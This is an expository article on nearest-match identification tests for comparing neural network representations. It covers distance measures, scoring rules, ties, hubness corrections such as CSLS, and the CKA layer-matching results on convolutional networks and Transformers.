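# Nearest-match identification tests for comparing representations across neural networks

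## How a nearest-match identification test works

A nearest-match identification test compares two neural networks, or two parts of the same network. The experimenter picks an item that both networks have processed, such as a word or a photograph, and takes the first network's internal numbers for it. The experimenter then finds the item whose numbers in the second network are closest to these and checks whether it is the same item. The score is the share of items matched correctly. Researchers applied such tests to small image classifiers in the 2010s and, by 2026, to language models from several organisations, mostly to find out whether separately trained networks arrange their inputs in the same way.

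Two other fields use nearly the same test. Computational linguists translate words by finding the nearest word vector in another language. People who maintain knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between named things) use the test to match entries in two graphs that refer to the same thing. Much of the detailed work on scoring and ties comes from these fields and applies to neural networks with little change.

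### Layers, tokens and distance

A neural network computes its output in a series of steps, or layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation, and its length is the same for every input. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compares five small language models that have between 17 and 49 layers and activations of either 1,536 or 2,048 numbers. A layer's activations over a set of inputs make up its representation.

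Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each layer produces one activation per token. A test on single tokens can use these activations directly, but a test on whole texts needs one vector per text, and researchers get it in different ways. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, used the activation of the last token. Gabriel and colleagues averaged over all tokens, after trying the first, middle and last token and the one with the largest activation. Averaging suited the four models in their set that were transformers, the standard design for language models. For the fifth model, Mamba, the last token separated the categories of text better, so averaging for all five may understate Mamba's scores.

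The test also requires a definition of closeness, such as Euclidean or cosine distance. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Cosine distance compares only the vectors' directions, not their lengths. It equals one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

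Euclidean and cosine distance can disagree about which candidate is nearest. Take x = (3, 4) and the candidates y = (6, 8) and z = (4, 3). The nearer candidate is z by Euclidean distance, at about 1.4 against 5 for y, but y by cosine distance, at 0 against 0.04, because y is x at twice the length. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, point out that cosine ranks candidates exactly as Euclidean distance does after rescaling all vectors to the same length, so the two can disagree only when the candidates differ in length. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tried both measures on BERT, an early transformer language model, and recovered more tokens with cosine.

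### The procedure

For tokens or whole inputs, the test runs as follows.

1. Choose N items and run both models on them.
2. Record one activation per item at a chosen layer of model A, and one per item at a chosen layer of model B.
3. Compute the distance from every activation in A to every activation in B. The result is a table with N rows and N columns.
4. In each row, find the smallest distance. Its column is the closest candidate.
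5. Count the row as correct if that column belongs to the same item, and divide the number of correct rows by N.

The N items on the B side are the candidate pool, and the resulting fraction is the top-1 accuracy. The experimenter need not use every item as a candidate. Brunner and colleagues searched only among the 26 to 92 tokens of the same sentence, while Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, searched for the match to each of 2,000 sentences among 200,000 sentences in the other language. Accuracies from such different set-ups can hardly be compared.

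### Three designs

Experiments that report a nearest match can differ in what they match and where they measure distance. Most use one of three designs.

**Matching layers by a similarity index.** When the items are whole layers, each representation is a table of activations with one row per input. The experimenter therefore needs a similarity index, a single number for how alike two tables are, rather than a distance between two vectors. A common index, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs within one layer, does the same within the other layer, and compares the two sets of results. Because CKA compares activations only within a layer, the two layers can have different widths.

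In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) turned this into an identification test. They trained image networks of identical architecture from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer of another and counted the match as correct only if both layers were in the same position. The networks had ten layers, so the pool of candidates was small. Unusually, they assumed that layers in the same position correspond and used the score to judge the similarity index. A low score is therefore evidence against the index and doesn't show whether the networks are alike.

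The procedure in the numbered list matches tokens or inputs by distance across two spaces. It makes a strong assumption that position 17 in an activation of model A means the same as position 17 in an activation of model B. This assumption fails immediately if the two models' activations have different lengths. It usually fails even when the lengths are equal, because training fixes neither the order of the axes nor their signs. Wolfram and Schein describe two networks whose activations are identical except for the order of their axes. Distances within each network would agree perfectly, but distances between the networks would be meaningless.

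*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that turn a text into one vector. As a baseline, it compared vectors from different models without conversion, in pools of 8,192 texts. For most pairs of models, top-1 accuracy was 0.00 and the correct text ranked around 4,100th on average, which is what random ordering would give. Among E5, GTE and Stella, however, the unconverted vectors identified the correct text 99 to 100% of the time. All three models build on BERT, which probably explains why their axes still correspond.

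When two models have no common space, the experimenter fits an alignment map on some of the items. This map is a function that carries activations from one model into the other's space, and the test score then reflects both the models and the map. Two layers of one model sometimes need no map, because they have the same width and the network computes the later activation from the earlier one. Brunner and colleagues matched BERT's hidden activations against its input vectors both with and without a learned map.

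One version of the test compares nearest neighbours inside each model. For a given input, the experimenter finds the nearest other input in model A's space and in model B's space, then checks whether the two are the same. The test measures distances only within each model, so the two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions, and rotating either one or reordering its axes doesn't change the result. Gabriel and colleagues used this test on 160 short texts.

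Mutual k-nearest neighbours, which Wolfram and Schein took from Huh and colleagues (2024), is the version of the test that uses more than one neighbour. For each input, it finds the k nearest other inputs in each model, counts how many appear on both lists, and divides by k, then averages the results over all inputs. In one example, Wolfram and Schein compared layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, using a news text about ice climbing in a pool of 2,048 texts. Seven of the 10 nearest neighbours were on both lists, so that text scored 0.7. The neighbours were unrelated to climbing, and many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

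In nearest-neighbour agreement, the k = 1 case, an input has no true counterpart in the pool because it is excluded from its own list of neighbours. An answer counts as "correct" if both models pick the same neighbour, even if that neighbour is a poor match for the input. The chance level is 1/(N − 1), or 0.0063 for 160 texts.

Nearest-neighbour agreement and cross-space matching can give quite different results for the same models. On their first set of texts, Gabriel and colleagues found an average nearest-neighbour agreement of 0.324. When they fitted linear maps between the models and matched texts the maps had not seen, in pools of 32, average top-1 accuracy was 0.816. The two measures also ranked the pairs of models differently. Pairs that included Mamba, which lacks the attention mechanism of the other four models, had the lowest agreement, yet the best single map ran between Mamba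 and a transformer. The study is small and the researchers wrote the texts themselves, but there is a general reason to expect such a gap. Matching an input correctly requires only that it stay roughly in place, whereas agreement depends on which of two almost equally close neighbours is closer, and a slight distortion can reverse their order.

### A worked example

Suppose models A and B have both processed the same four tokens and their activations already share a common space. The table gives the distance from each token in A (rows) to each token in B (columns). The true counterparts lie on the diagonal.

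| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **A2** | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| **A3** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **A4** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In row A1, the smallest distance is 0.2, in column B1, so the match is correct. In row A2, the smallest is 0.3, also in column B1, but the true counterpart, B2, is at 0.4, so the match is wrong. In row A3, the smallest is 0.3, in column B3, so the match is correct. In row A4, the smallest is 0.5, in column B3, but the true counterpart, B4, is at 0.6, so the match is wrong. Top-1 accuracy is therefore 2/4.

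If every candidate were equally likely to be closest, the expected top-1 accuracy would be 1/N, here 1/4. That figure alone is not enough to tell whether a particular score could be luck, so researchers usually compare the score with scores from shuffled pairings.

### Scoring without partial credit

A2 and A4 each missed by 0.1 and score zero, just as they would have if they had missed by 0.6. This rule is harsh, but it gives the score a fixed meaning. A top-1 accuracy of 0.6 means that for 60% of the items, the counterpart was closer than every other candidate in the pool. A CKA or average cosine similarity of 0.6 has no similar fixed meaning, because what counts as high for either depends on how spread out the activations are.

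Jha and colleagues converted vectors for a set of patient records from one model, Granite, into the space of another, GTE. The converted vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to their targets, but top-1 accuracy was 0.08, presumably because the records resembled each other so much that 0.85 was not close enough to tell them apart. The unconverted vectors of E5 and Stella had an average cosine similarity of only 0.38, yet identification was almost perfect. Top-1 accuracy is therefore the relevant measure for a claim that one model's activation singles out a particular input in another model, since average similarity can be misleadingly high or low.

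Strict scoring ignores the size of the margin, so a correct match by 0.4 (A1) counts the same as one by 0.2 (A3). It also treats all wrong answers alike, so confusing "car" with "automobile" lowers the score as much as confusing "car" with a comma. Near the top of the scale, it stops distinguishing between models, because two models that both score 1.00 may have very different margins.

### Scores that give partial credit

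Several scores use the counterpart's rank, which is its position when the candidates are sorted from nearest to farthest. In the example, the four ranks are 1, 2, 1 and 2.

| Score | How to compute it | Four-token example | Random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | share of items with rank 1 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Top-2 accuracy | share of items with rank 1 or 2 | 4/4 | 2/4 |
| Mean rank | average of the ranks (lower is better) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
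| Mean reciprocal rank | average of 1/rank | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Pairwise comparison | share of wrong candidates farther away than the counterpart | 10/12 | 1/2 |

Top-k accuracy extends the strict rule to the first k places, which raises the chance level to k/N. In *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, a study of how knowledge-graph researchers score their matches, Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020) note that this measure is easy to interpret but ignores differences beyond the cut-off, so a counterpart in place k + 1 counts the same as one in place 10,000. In the example, top-2 accuracy is perfect, but this means little with only four candidates.

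Mean rank changes whenever a correct match moves up or down the list, even far from the top, and a few bad misses can dominate it. Two of the conversions that Jha and colleagues tested had the same top-1 accuracy, 0.99, but one had a mean rank of 1.19 and the other 5.19. In the second case, the correct matches for a handful of texts must have ranked hundreds or thousands of places down. Mean rank also can't be interpreted without the pool size. Berrendorf and colleagues observe that a mean rank of 10 is excellent among a million candidates but roughly what guessing gives among twenty. They propose an adjusted version, which divides (mean rank − 1) by the value expected from guessing and subtracts the result from 1. It is 1 for perfect matching and 0 for guessing. In the example it is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or 0.67.

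Mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by each counterpart's rank, is a compromise between top-1 accuracy and mean rank. A counterpart that slips from place 1 to place 2 loses 0.5, and one that slips from place 2 to place 100 loses only 0.49 more. Berrendorf and colleagues advise against relying on it. The average is hard to interpret because a value of about 0.5 can mean that every counterpart came second, or that half came first and the rest ranked too low to add much.

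Pairwise comparison tests the counterpart against one wrong candidate at a time. A1 and A3 win all three of their comparisons and A2 and A4 win two each, for a total of ten out of twelve. The chance level is 1/2 whatever the pool size. For N candidates, the score is a rescaled mean rank, (N − mean rank)/(N − 1). It can be high even when the counterpart is never the nearest match. With 1,000 candidates, a counterpart that always ranks 50th gives a pairwise score of 0.95 and a top-1 accuracy of zero.

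Neighbour overlap, the score used in mutual k-nearest neighbours, gives a different kind of partial credit, based on how many of an input's nearest neighbours two models share, as with the 7 out of 10. It does not test whether the input itself can be identified. It also requires the distances within each model, which the four-token table does not contain.

### Ties and duplicate items

Suppose the distance from A2 to B1 were 0.4 instead of 0.3. B1 and B2 would then tie for A2, and the result would depend on how the program handles ties. Berrendorf and colleagues read the published code of many matching studies and found several conventions. An optimistic rank places the counterpart first among the tied candidates, which would give A2 rank 1 and a top-1 accuracy of 3/4. A pessimistic rank places it last, which would give 2/4. Other programs sort the list and use whatever position the counterpart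 lands in. Berrendorf and colleagues recommend the midpoint of the optimistic and pessimistic ranks, here 1.5. Top-1 accuracy can similarly be averaged over the possible orders, so that a two-way tie counts as half a match and the accuracy in this example is 2.5/4.

The optimistic convention is dangerous because it can give a useless layer a high score. If a layer produced the same activation for every input, all distances would be equal, every counterpart would have optimistic rank 1, and the layer would score 100%. Breaking ties by list order can also inflate scores. *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?* (2026) finds that a family of programs for testing recommendation systems puts the correct item first in the candidate list and breaks ties by list order, so the correct item tends to win ties. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026), also about recommendation,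 advises reporting the candidate order and the tie-breaking rule, and repeating the measurement under a different rule where ties could matter.

Exact ties between long activations are rare unless the pool contains duplicates, which are easy to include by accident. In most current language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so two texts that open with the same five tokens have identical activations for all five at every layer. These copies are indistinguishable, so an experimenter must either remove them or accept any copy as correct. Knowledge-graph researchers commonly use a version of removal. Before ranking each correct answer, they delete the others from the pool.

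Repeated words are a milder case. BERT's input vectors include a component for the token's position, so two occurrences of "the" in one sentence have different vectors. A strict score counts a confusion between them as an error. That is appropriate when a study tests whether an activation encodes the word's place in the sentence, but the confusion is harmless when the study tests only whether the activation still encodes the word's identity.

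### Direction, mutual matches and one-to-one assignment

In the example, each token of A was matched to its nearest token in B. The reverse search goes down the columns to find the nearest token in A for each token of B. B1, B2 and B3 each find their counterpart, but B4 fails because A3, at 0.5, is nearer than A4, at 0.6. Top-1 accuracy is therefore 3/4 from B to A, compared with 2/4 from A to B, on the same sixteen numbers. The two directions can differ because one token can be nearest to another without the reverse being true. For example, B1 is the nearest candidate to A2, but A1 is the nearest to B1.

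When Gabriel and colleagues fitted a separate linear map for each direction, the two directions of a pair differed by up to 0.16. The difference was at most 0.06 after they rotated all five models into one common space. A study that reports only one direction should say which, and an average of the two can hide a large difference between them.

A mutual match is a pair in which each item is the other's nearest. The example has two, A1 with B1 and A3 with B3, and both are correct. A2 and A4 drop out because their nearest candidates have closer partners. Requiring mutual matches therefore gives fewer matches but more reliable ones. Conneau and colleagues chose this tradeoff when they built translation dictionaries without any human translations to start from. Keeping only mutual matches made the dictionary much smaller and more accurate. The share of mutual matches that are correct, 2 out of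 2 here, will nearly always look better than the share of all items correctly matched, 2 out of 4.

One-to-one assignment uses each candidate exactly once and chooses the pairing with the smallest total distance. In the example, the diagonal pairing totals 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.5. The next-best pairing, which matches A3 to B4 and A4 to B3, totals 1.6. The assignment therefore matches all four tokens correctly, while the row-by-row search matched only two. A2 is no longer matched to B1 because that would leave A1 with a much more distant candidate.

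The improvement comes from using the fact that every token has exactly one counterpart in the pool. Because the assignment decides all the rows jointly, a score of 4/4 is weaker evidence about any single row than a top-1 accuracy of 4/4 would be. An assignment also can never have exactly one error, because giving one item the wrong partner leaves at least one other item with the wrong partner too. The choice between the two rules goes back to early work on individual units of image networks. Kornblith and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Li and co-workers that paired units across networks both under the one-to-one constraint and with reuse allowed.

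Assignment cannot create a common space either. Jha and colleagues ran several assignment algorithms on their unconverted vectors and kept the best result for each pair of models. Top-1 accuracy stayed at 0.00 for every pair on which the plain nearest-match search had failed.

### Hubs

In both of the example's errors, one candidate is nearest to two items. B1 is nearest to both A1 and A2, and B3 is nearest to both A3 and A4, so B2 and B4 are not nearest to any item. A candidate that is nearest to many items is called a hub, and one that is nearest to none is called an anti-hub. Hubs are usually identified by their k-occurrence, the number of items that have a candidate among their k nearest. For k = 1, the counts for B1 to B4 are 2, 0, 2 and 0.

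*A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) uses a simpler summary, the share of candidates that are the nearest neighbour of at least one item. A low share means many hubs. The share is 2/4 in the example and was about 56% for the study's English and Italian word vectors. When items and candidates correspond one to one, top-1 accuracy cannot exceed this share, because each correct match needs a different candidate.

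High dimensionality is a major cause of hubs. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 distances between points drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. In three dimensions, some of the distances are close to zero. In 300 dimensions, none is below 20 and most are around 25, so every point is about equally far from every other. A point slightly nearer the centre of the distribution is then slightly nearer to almost every other point, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of many points it has nothing in common with.

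The same happens with real activations. Nielsen and colleagues compared 20-word extracts by their last-token activations in the final layer of five language models. They found strong hubs, which turned up as neighbours of extracts with unrelated meanings. They advise correcting for hubs before drawing conclusions from such distances, except in the comparison a language model makes when it predicts the next token. There the hubs are common tokens such as "the" and the comma, which are often the right prediction.

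The best-known correction, from Conneau and colleagues, is cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS). It replaces the cosine similarity of an item a and a candidate b with

CSLS(a, b) = 2 cos(a, b) − r(a) − r(b),

where r(a) is the average cosine similarity between a and its K nearest candidates, and r(b) the average between b and its K nearest items. A hub has a high r(b) and so pays a penalty, while an isolated candidate gains. Within a single row r(a) is the same for all candidates and only r(b) can alter their order.

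If the distances in the example are cosine distances and K = 2, B1 has similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 to its two nearest items, so r(B1) = 0.75. Similarly, r(B2) = 0.5 and r(A2) = 0.65. For A2, the hub B1 now scores 1.4 − 0.65 − 0.75 = 0, and the true counterpart B2 scores 1.2 − 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.05, so A2 is correctly matched to B2. A4 is still wrongly matched to B3, which scores −0.05, while B4 scores −0.10. Top-1 accuracy rises from 2/4 to 3/4.

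Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, correct for hubs, which are candidates similar to many items. They convert similarities into probabilities by dividing each candidate's scores by their sum over all the items it might match. A hub's sum is large, so its probability of matching any one item is small.

These corrections can change a result more than many differences between models do. Conneau and colleagues matched Italian sentences to their English translations and got 53.5% right with plain nearest neighbour and 69.5% with CSLS. From English to Italian, the figures were 42.6% and 66.1%. Both methods used the same alignment map, so the gap of up to 23.5 percentage points came from the rule for choosing the nearest candidate. The correction makes scores harder to interpret, since the score for one item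 now depends on which other items are in the test. But without a correction, a low top-1 accuracy may reflect a few badly placed candidates and be a poor measure of how well the two representations correspond.

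## Finding corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights

Two networks of the same design that start from different random weights and train on the same data usually reach about the same accuracy, though their final weights have little in common. From 2015 to 2018, several research groups tried to find out whether such networks learn the same thing. Some found considerable similarity and others found almost none, and it was unclear whether the networks really differed or the similarity measures were flawed. The 2019 layer-matching test was a way to check the measures.

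### Matching single units

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks closely followed AlexNet, a 2012 design that begins with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5). Each unit of a convolutional layer applies one small filter at every position of the image. The four networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

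Li and colleagues recorded every unit's activations on the validation images and measured how strongly each unit in one network correlated with each unit in the same layer of another. They then used many-to-one matching, which pairs each unit with the one it correlates with most strongly, so several units can share a partner. They also used one-to-one matching, in which each unit has a different partner and the total correlation across pairs is as high as possible.

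In conv1, the best pairs had correlations close to 1 and the worst had correlations around 0.3. Deeper layers matched less well than conv1. The share of units with no partner correlated above 0.5 rose from 17% in conv1 to 37% in conv2, 63% in conv3 and 92% in conv4, then fell to 75% in conv5. The choice of correlation made little difference. When Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which also picks up non-linear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same.

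The two versions agreed on the partner for most of the well-matched units. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggested that networks may use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching gives the sixth filter an almost unrelated partner. One-to-one assignment helps when every item has a counterpart, as tokens do, but units may not have one.

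To allow for such cases, Li and colleagues also predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Predicting a unit reasonably well took an average of 4.7 units in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. From conv3 to conv5 the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues did not fully understand why. They concluded that the networks shared a core of features, some spread over small groups of units, and that each network also had rarer features of its own.

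None of this was an identification test, because the units had no correct matches to check against. The units of a layer can change places without changing the network's output, as long as their outgoing weights move with them, so unit 12 of one network has no designated counterpart in another. Li and colleagues could therefore measure only how good the best match was.

### Comparing layers as subspaces

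If features are spread over groups of units, it makes more sense to compare whole layers. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats each unit as a list of its activations over a set of inputs, and a layer as the subspace these lists span, which is the set of all their weighted sums. It compares two subspaces with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds the two weighted sums of units, one from each layer, that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The similarity of the layers is the average of these correlations.

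Plain CCA gives every direction the same weight, including directions in which the activations hardly vary. Raghu and colleagues considered many of these to be noise, so their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first keeps only enough directions to account for 99% of the variance in each layer. They had some evidence that a few directions matter most, since a network classified images nearly as well after they reduced a layer of 512 units to the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest.

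Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, set a stricter condition. A group of units in one network matches a group in the other if every unit in either group is approximately a weighted sum of the units in the other group, to within a chosen error. To find the largest match between two layers, their algorithm starts with all the units of both and repeatedly deletes any unit that the other layer's remaining units cannot reproduce, until there are none left to delete. The similarity of the two layers is the share of units that remain.

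Wang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet networks, five of each design, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In most convolutional layers, very few units remained after matching, and in deep networks almost none did. Layers near the input and the output matched better, which Wang and colleagues attributed to both networks receiving the same images and to accurate networks having to produce similar outputs. Even in these layers, they found very few matches between single units or small groups.

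These low scores are hard to interpret. A unit either passes the error threshold or drops out, and a dropped unit can no longer help to reproduce others, so one deletion can lead to more. The error is also relative to each unit's own activations, so a unit that hardly responds to anything counts as much as a very active one. Two untrained networks also matched to some extent. Wang and colleagues ended by asking whether the networks had learned different representations or whether subspace matching was a poor measure of similarity.

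### A test with a known answer

Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity indexes on a case where the right answer seemed obvious. If two networks differ only in their starting weights, layers in the same position should match. They called this test a sanity check because any reasonable index should pass it. An index that fails cannot be used to show that two networks differ.

The test used ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 89.4%, and compared their activations on the training images. It excluded the tenth layer, which produces the class scores, so each layer had nine candidates in the other network. With 90 ordered pairs of networks and nine layers to match per pair, the test consisted of 810 matches for each index.

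### Which changes an index should leave out of account

Similarity indexes differ mainly in their invariances, meaning the changes to a layer that don't affect the score.

- An invertible linear map replaces each unit with a weighted sum of all the units, in a way that a second map can undo. It can stretch some directions and shrink others.
- An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects the activations. Reordering the units is a special case. All distances between inputs stay the same.
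- Isotropic scaling multiplies all the activations by one positive number.

Raghu and colleagues wanted an index that is invariant to invertible linear maps, and CCA has this property. The argument for this invariance is that such a map need not affect what the network computes. If A transforms a layer's activations, the next layer can apply the inverse of A before its own weights, and the output stays the same.

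Kornblith and colleagues objected that training is sensitive to these maps. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching one direction changes what a network learns. They also found that networks with different starting weights developed similar high-variance directions. Information about scale is therefore consistent across networks, and an index that discards it can't distinguish a pair of layers that agree only in their highest-variance directions from a pair that agree only in their lowest-variance ones.

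Another objection to indexes that are invariant to invertible linear maps is that they give the same score to every layer with at least as many units as there are inputs, provided that the inputs' activations are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others).

Suppose a layer has three units, each responding to only one of three inputs. With inputs as rows and units as columns, its activation matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this matrix by any invertible matrix A gives A. An index that is invariant to invertible linear transformations must then give this layer the same score as any other three-unit layer with an invertible activation matrix, even if the two layers arrange the inputs very differently.

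The general proof is similar. Let X and Y be the tables for two layers, each with p units, on n inputs, where p is at least n. Adding p − n suitable rows to each table makes both square and invertible, so XA = Y for some invertible matrix A. For the index s and any third layer Z, it follows that s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

All such layers have the same similarity score, so no rule can pick out the most similar one. This condition can occur in practice, because some convolutional layers have more units than there are images in the training set.

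Kornblith and colleagues therefore prefer an index that is invariant to orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling, but not to stretching individual directions. Adding invariance to stretching would bring back the problem by making the index invariant to every invertible linear map, since each such map consists of a rotation or reflection, a separate rescaling of each axis, and another rotation or reflection.

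### The CKA formula

Let X and Y be the activation tables of two layers, with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's average. The linear version of CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator is the sum of the squared products between every unit of X and every unit of Y. It can also be calculated from the inputs: for every pair of inputs, multiply their dot product in X by their dot product in Y, then add up the results. CKA is thus the cosine similarity between two tables, each of which lists how similar every pair of inputs is within one layer. It runs from 0 to 1.

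For example, layer X has one unit, with activations −1, 0 and 1 for three inputs. Layer Y has two units, one with the same activations as X and the other with activations 1, −2 and 1. ‖YᵀX‖² is 4, ‖XᵀX‖ is 2 and ‖YᵀY‖ is √40, or 6.32, so CKA is 0.32. CCA gives the maximum score of 1 because Y contains everything in X. If the second unit of Y shrinks to a tenth of its size, CKA rises to more than 0.99 and CCA stays at 1. CKA weights each direction by its variance in both layers, so large differences between the layers lower the score much more than small ones.

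CKA also works with other ways of measuring how similar two inputs are. Kornblith and colleagues tried a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the inputs' activations. They set σ, which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, to a fraction of the median distance. With a fraction of 0.8, two inputs at the median distance have a similarity of 0.46. With 0.2, their similarity is practically zero, so only close neighbours affect the score.

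### The accuracies

The table shows the share of layers that each index matched correctly. It also includes a later experiment on Transformers, with the lowest and highest results across the four places where Kornblith and colleagues recorded activations.

| Index | Invariant to invertible linear maps | Convolutional networks (%) | Transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | yes | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
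| CCA, mean squared correlation | yes | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | if the same directions are kept | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | if the same directions are kept | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) | no | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | for one of the two layers | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear HSIC | no | 22.2 | not reported |
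| Linear CKA | no | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 | no | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 | no | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 | no | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |
| Chance | | 11.1 | 8.3 |

On the convolutional networks, linear CKA made about six errors in 810 matches. The next most accurate kind of index was linear regression, which measures how much of one layer's variance a linear map from the other can explain. It matched 45.4% of layers correctly. PWCCA, which weights each canonical correlation by how much of the layer it accounts for, scored 11.1%, barely above the 10.6% of plain CCA with squared correlations. Kornblith and colleagues also tried SVCCA with variance cut-offs other than 99%, but none showed the order of the layers.

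With nine candidates, random guessing would be right 1/9 of the time, or 11.1%. An index that always picks the same layer gets the same score, since that layer is the correct answer in one case out of nine. Something like this probably happened with linear HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion), which is essentially CKA without the denominator. Layers with large activations score highly on it whatever they are compared with. Its accuracy was 22.2%, or two ninths, which is what it would score if it matched only two of the nine layers correctly in every pair of networks.

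The mean CCA correlation scored 1.4%, or about 11 correct matches, where guessing would give about 90. That shortfall is too large to be chance, and it means that the index consistently gave higher values to particular wrong layers, so it reflected something other than the correspondence.

Width was probably responsible. If two layers are unrelated and the wider one has p units, their mean squared canonical correlation over n inputs is still about p/n, because a wide layer contains so many directions that some correlate by accident. Raghu and colleagues recommended counting every position of a filter as a separate unit when comparing layers at different depths. By that count, the first layer of the small CIFAR-10 networks has 16,384 units and the last convolutional layer has 2,304. With 50,000 training images, a later layer of 2,304 units would have a baseline of about 0.33 when compared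 with an unrelated first layer, but about 0.05 when compared with its own counterpart. The true counterpart has to make up that difference to be the closest match.

Kornblith and colleagues answered part of the question that Wang and colleagues had left open by showing that the networks did have a common layer structure, which several older indexes had failed to detect. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) later reported the same correspondence in five ResNet-18 networks, but it averaged the similarities over the networks before looking for the closest layer, which makes the test easier.

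The 99.3% accuracy means only that the correct layer was nearly always more similar than the other eight. This could happen with a CKA of 0.9 or 0.4, so the accuracy doesn't measure how much the networks have in common. Kornblith and colleagues found that the directions two networks shared were mainly those with the highest variance. In the last layer before the class scores, which has 64 units, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. This fits the low subspace matches of 2018 quite well. Two networks can have a high CKA because they share a few high-variance directions, even if differences in many low-variance directions make it hard to reproduce individual units.

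### The same test on Transformers

Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten Transformers to translate English into German. They compared the encoders, the parts of the networks that process the English text, using activations from 75,804 tokens. Each encoder had 12 sublayers, alternating between self-attention, which combines information from different tokens, and feed-forward networks, which process each token separately. With 12 candidates, chance accuracy was 1/12, or 8.3%.

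Every index did much better than chance. The lowest accuracy was 36.9%, for linear regression. Mean CCA correlation, which scored 1.4% on the convolutional networks, reached 85% or more. This supports the explanation based on width: all the sublayers were equally wide, so none had an advantage, and there were far more tokens than units.

The ranking of the indexes also changed. After the residual connection, which adds a sublayer's input to its output, linear CKA identified 73.6% of the sublayers and CCA with squared correlations identified 95.2%. One possible reason is that the addition carries the directions with the most variance almost unchanged from one sublayer to the next. Linear CKA depends mostly on those directions, whereas CCA weights all directions equally, including the small changes that distinguish the sublayers. Linear CKA was also less accurate on GPT-2 language models. *Inference-Time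 Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) measured 69% for the small version and 61% for the medium one.

In other places, the invariance of CCA was a disadvantage. Each sublayer first normalises its input and then multiplies each unit by a learned constant. This multiplication doesn't affect CCA, so its accuracy using the mean correlation was 85.3% both before and after. The accuracy of linear CKA rose from 78.6% to 95.6% with the multiplication, because the constants differed between attention and feed-forward sublayers in a way that was consistent across networks.

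The test is also limited because it compares a layer only with the other network's layers, never with the other layers of its own network. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) included comparisons within a network, using two BERT models with different starting weights. By PWCCA, the seventh layers of the two models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own model. An index can therefore identify the right sublayer in most cases and still give a larger distance for a change of starting weights than for a change of depth. Later researchers added harder tests partly because passing this one proves little about an index.

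### Errors of one layer and errors of eight

When the correct answer is layer 1, exact scoring treats layer 2 as just as wrong as layer 9. An index that always chose the layer after the correct one would score 0%, even though it was off by only one layer each time. Mean CCA correlation's score of 1.4% therefore isn't enough to tell whether its choices were slightly or wildly wrong.

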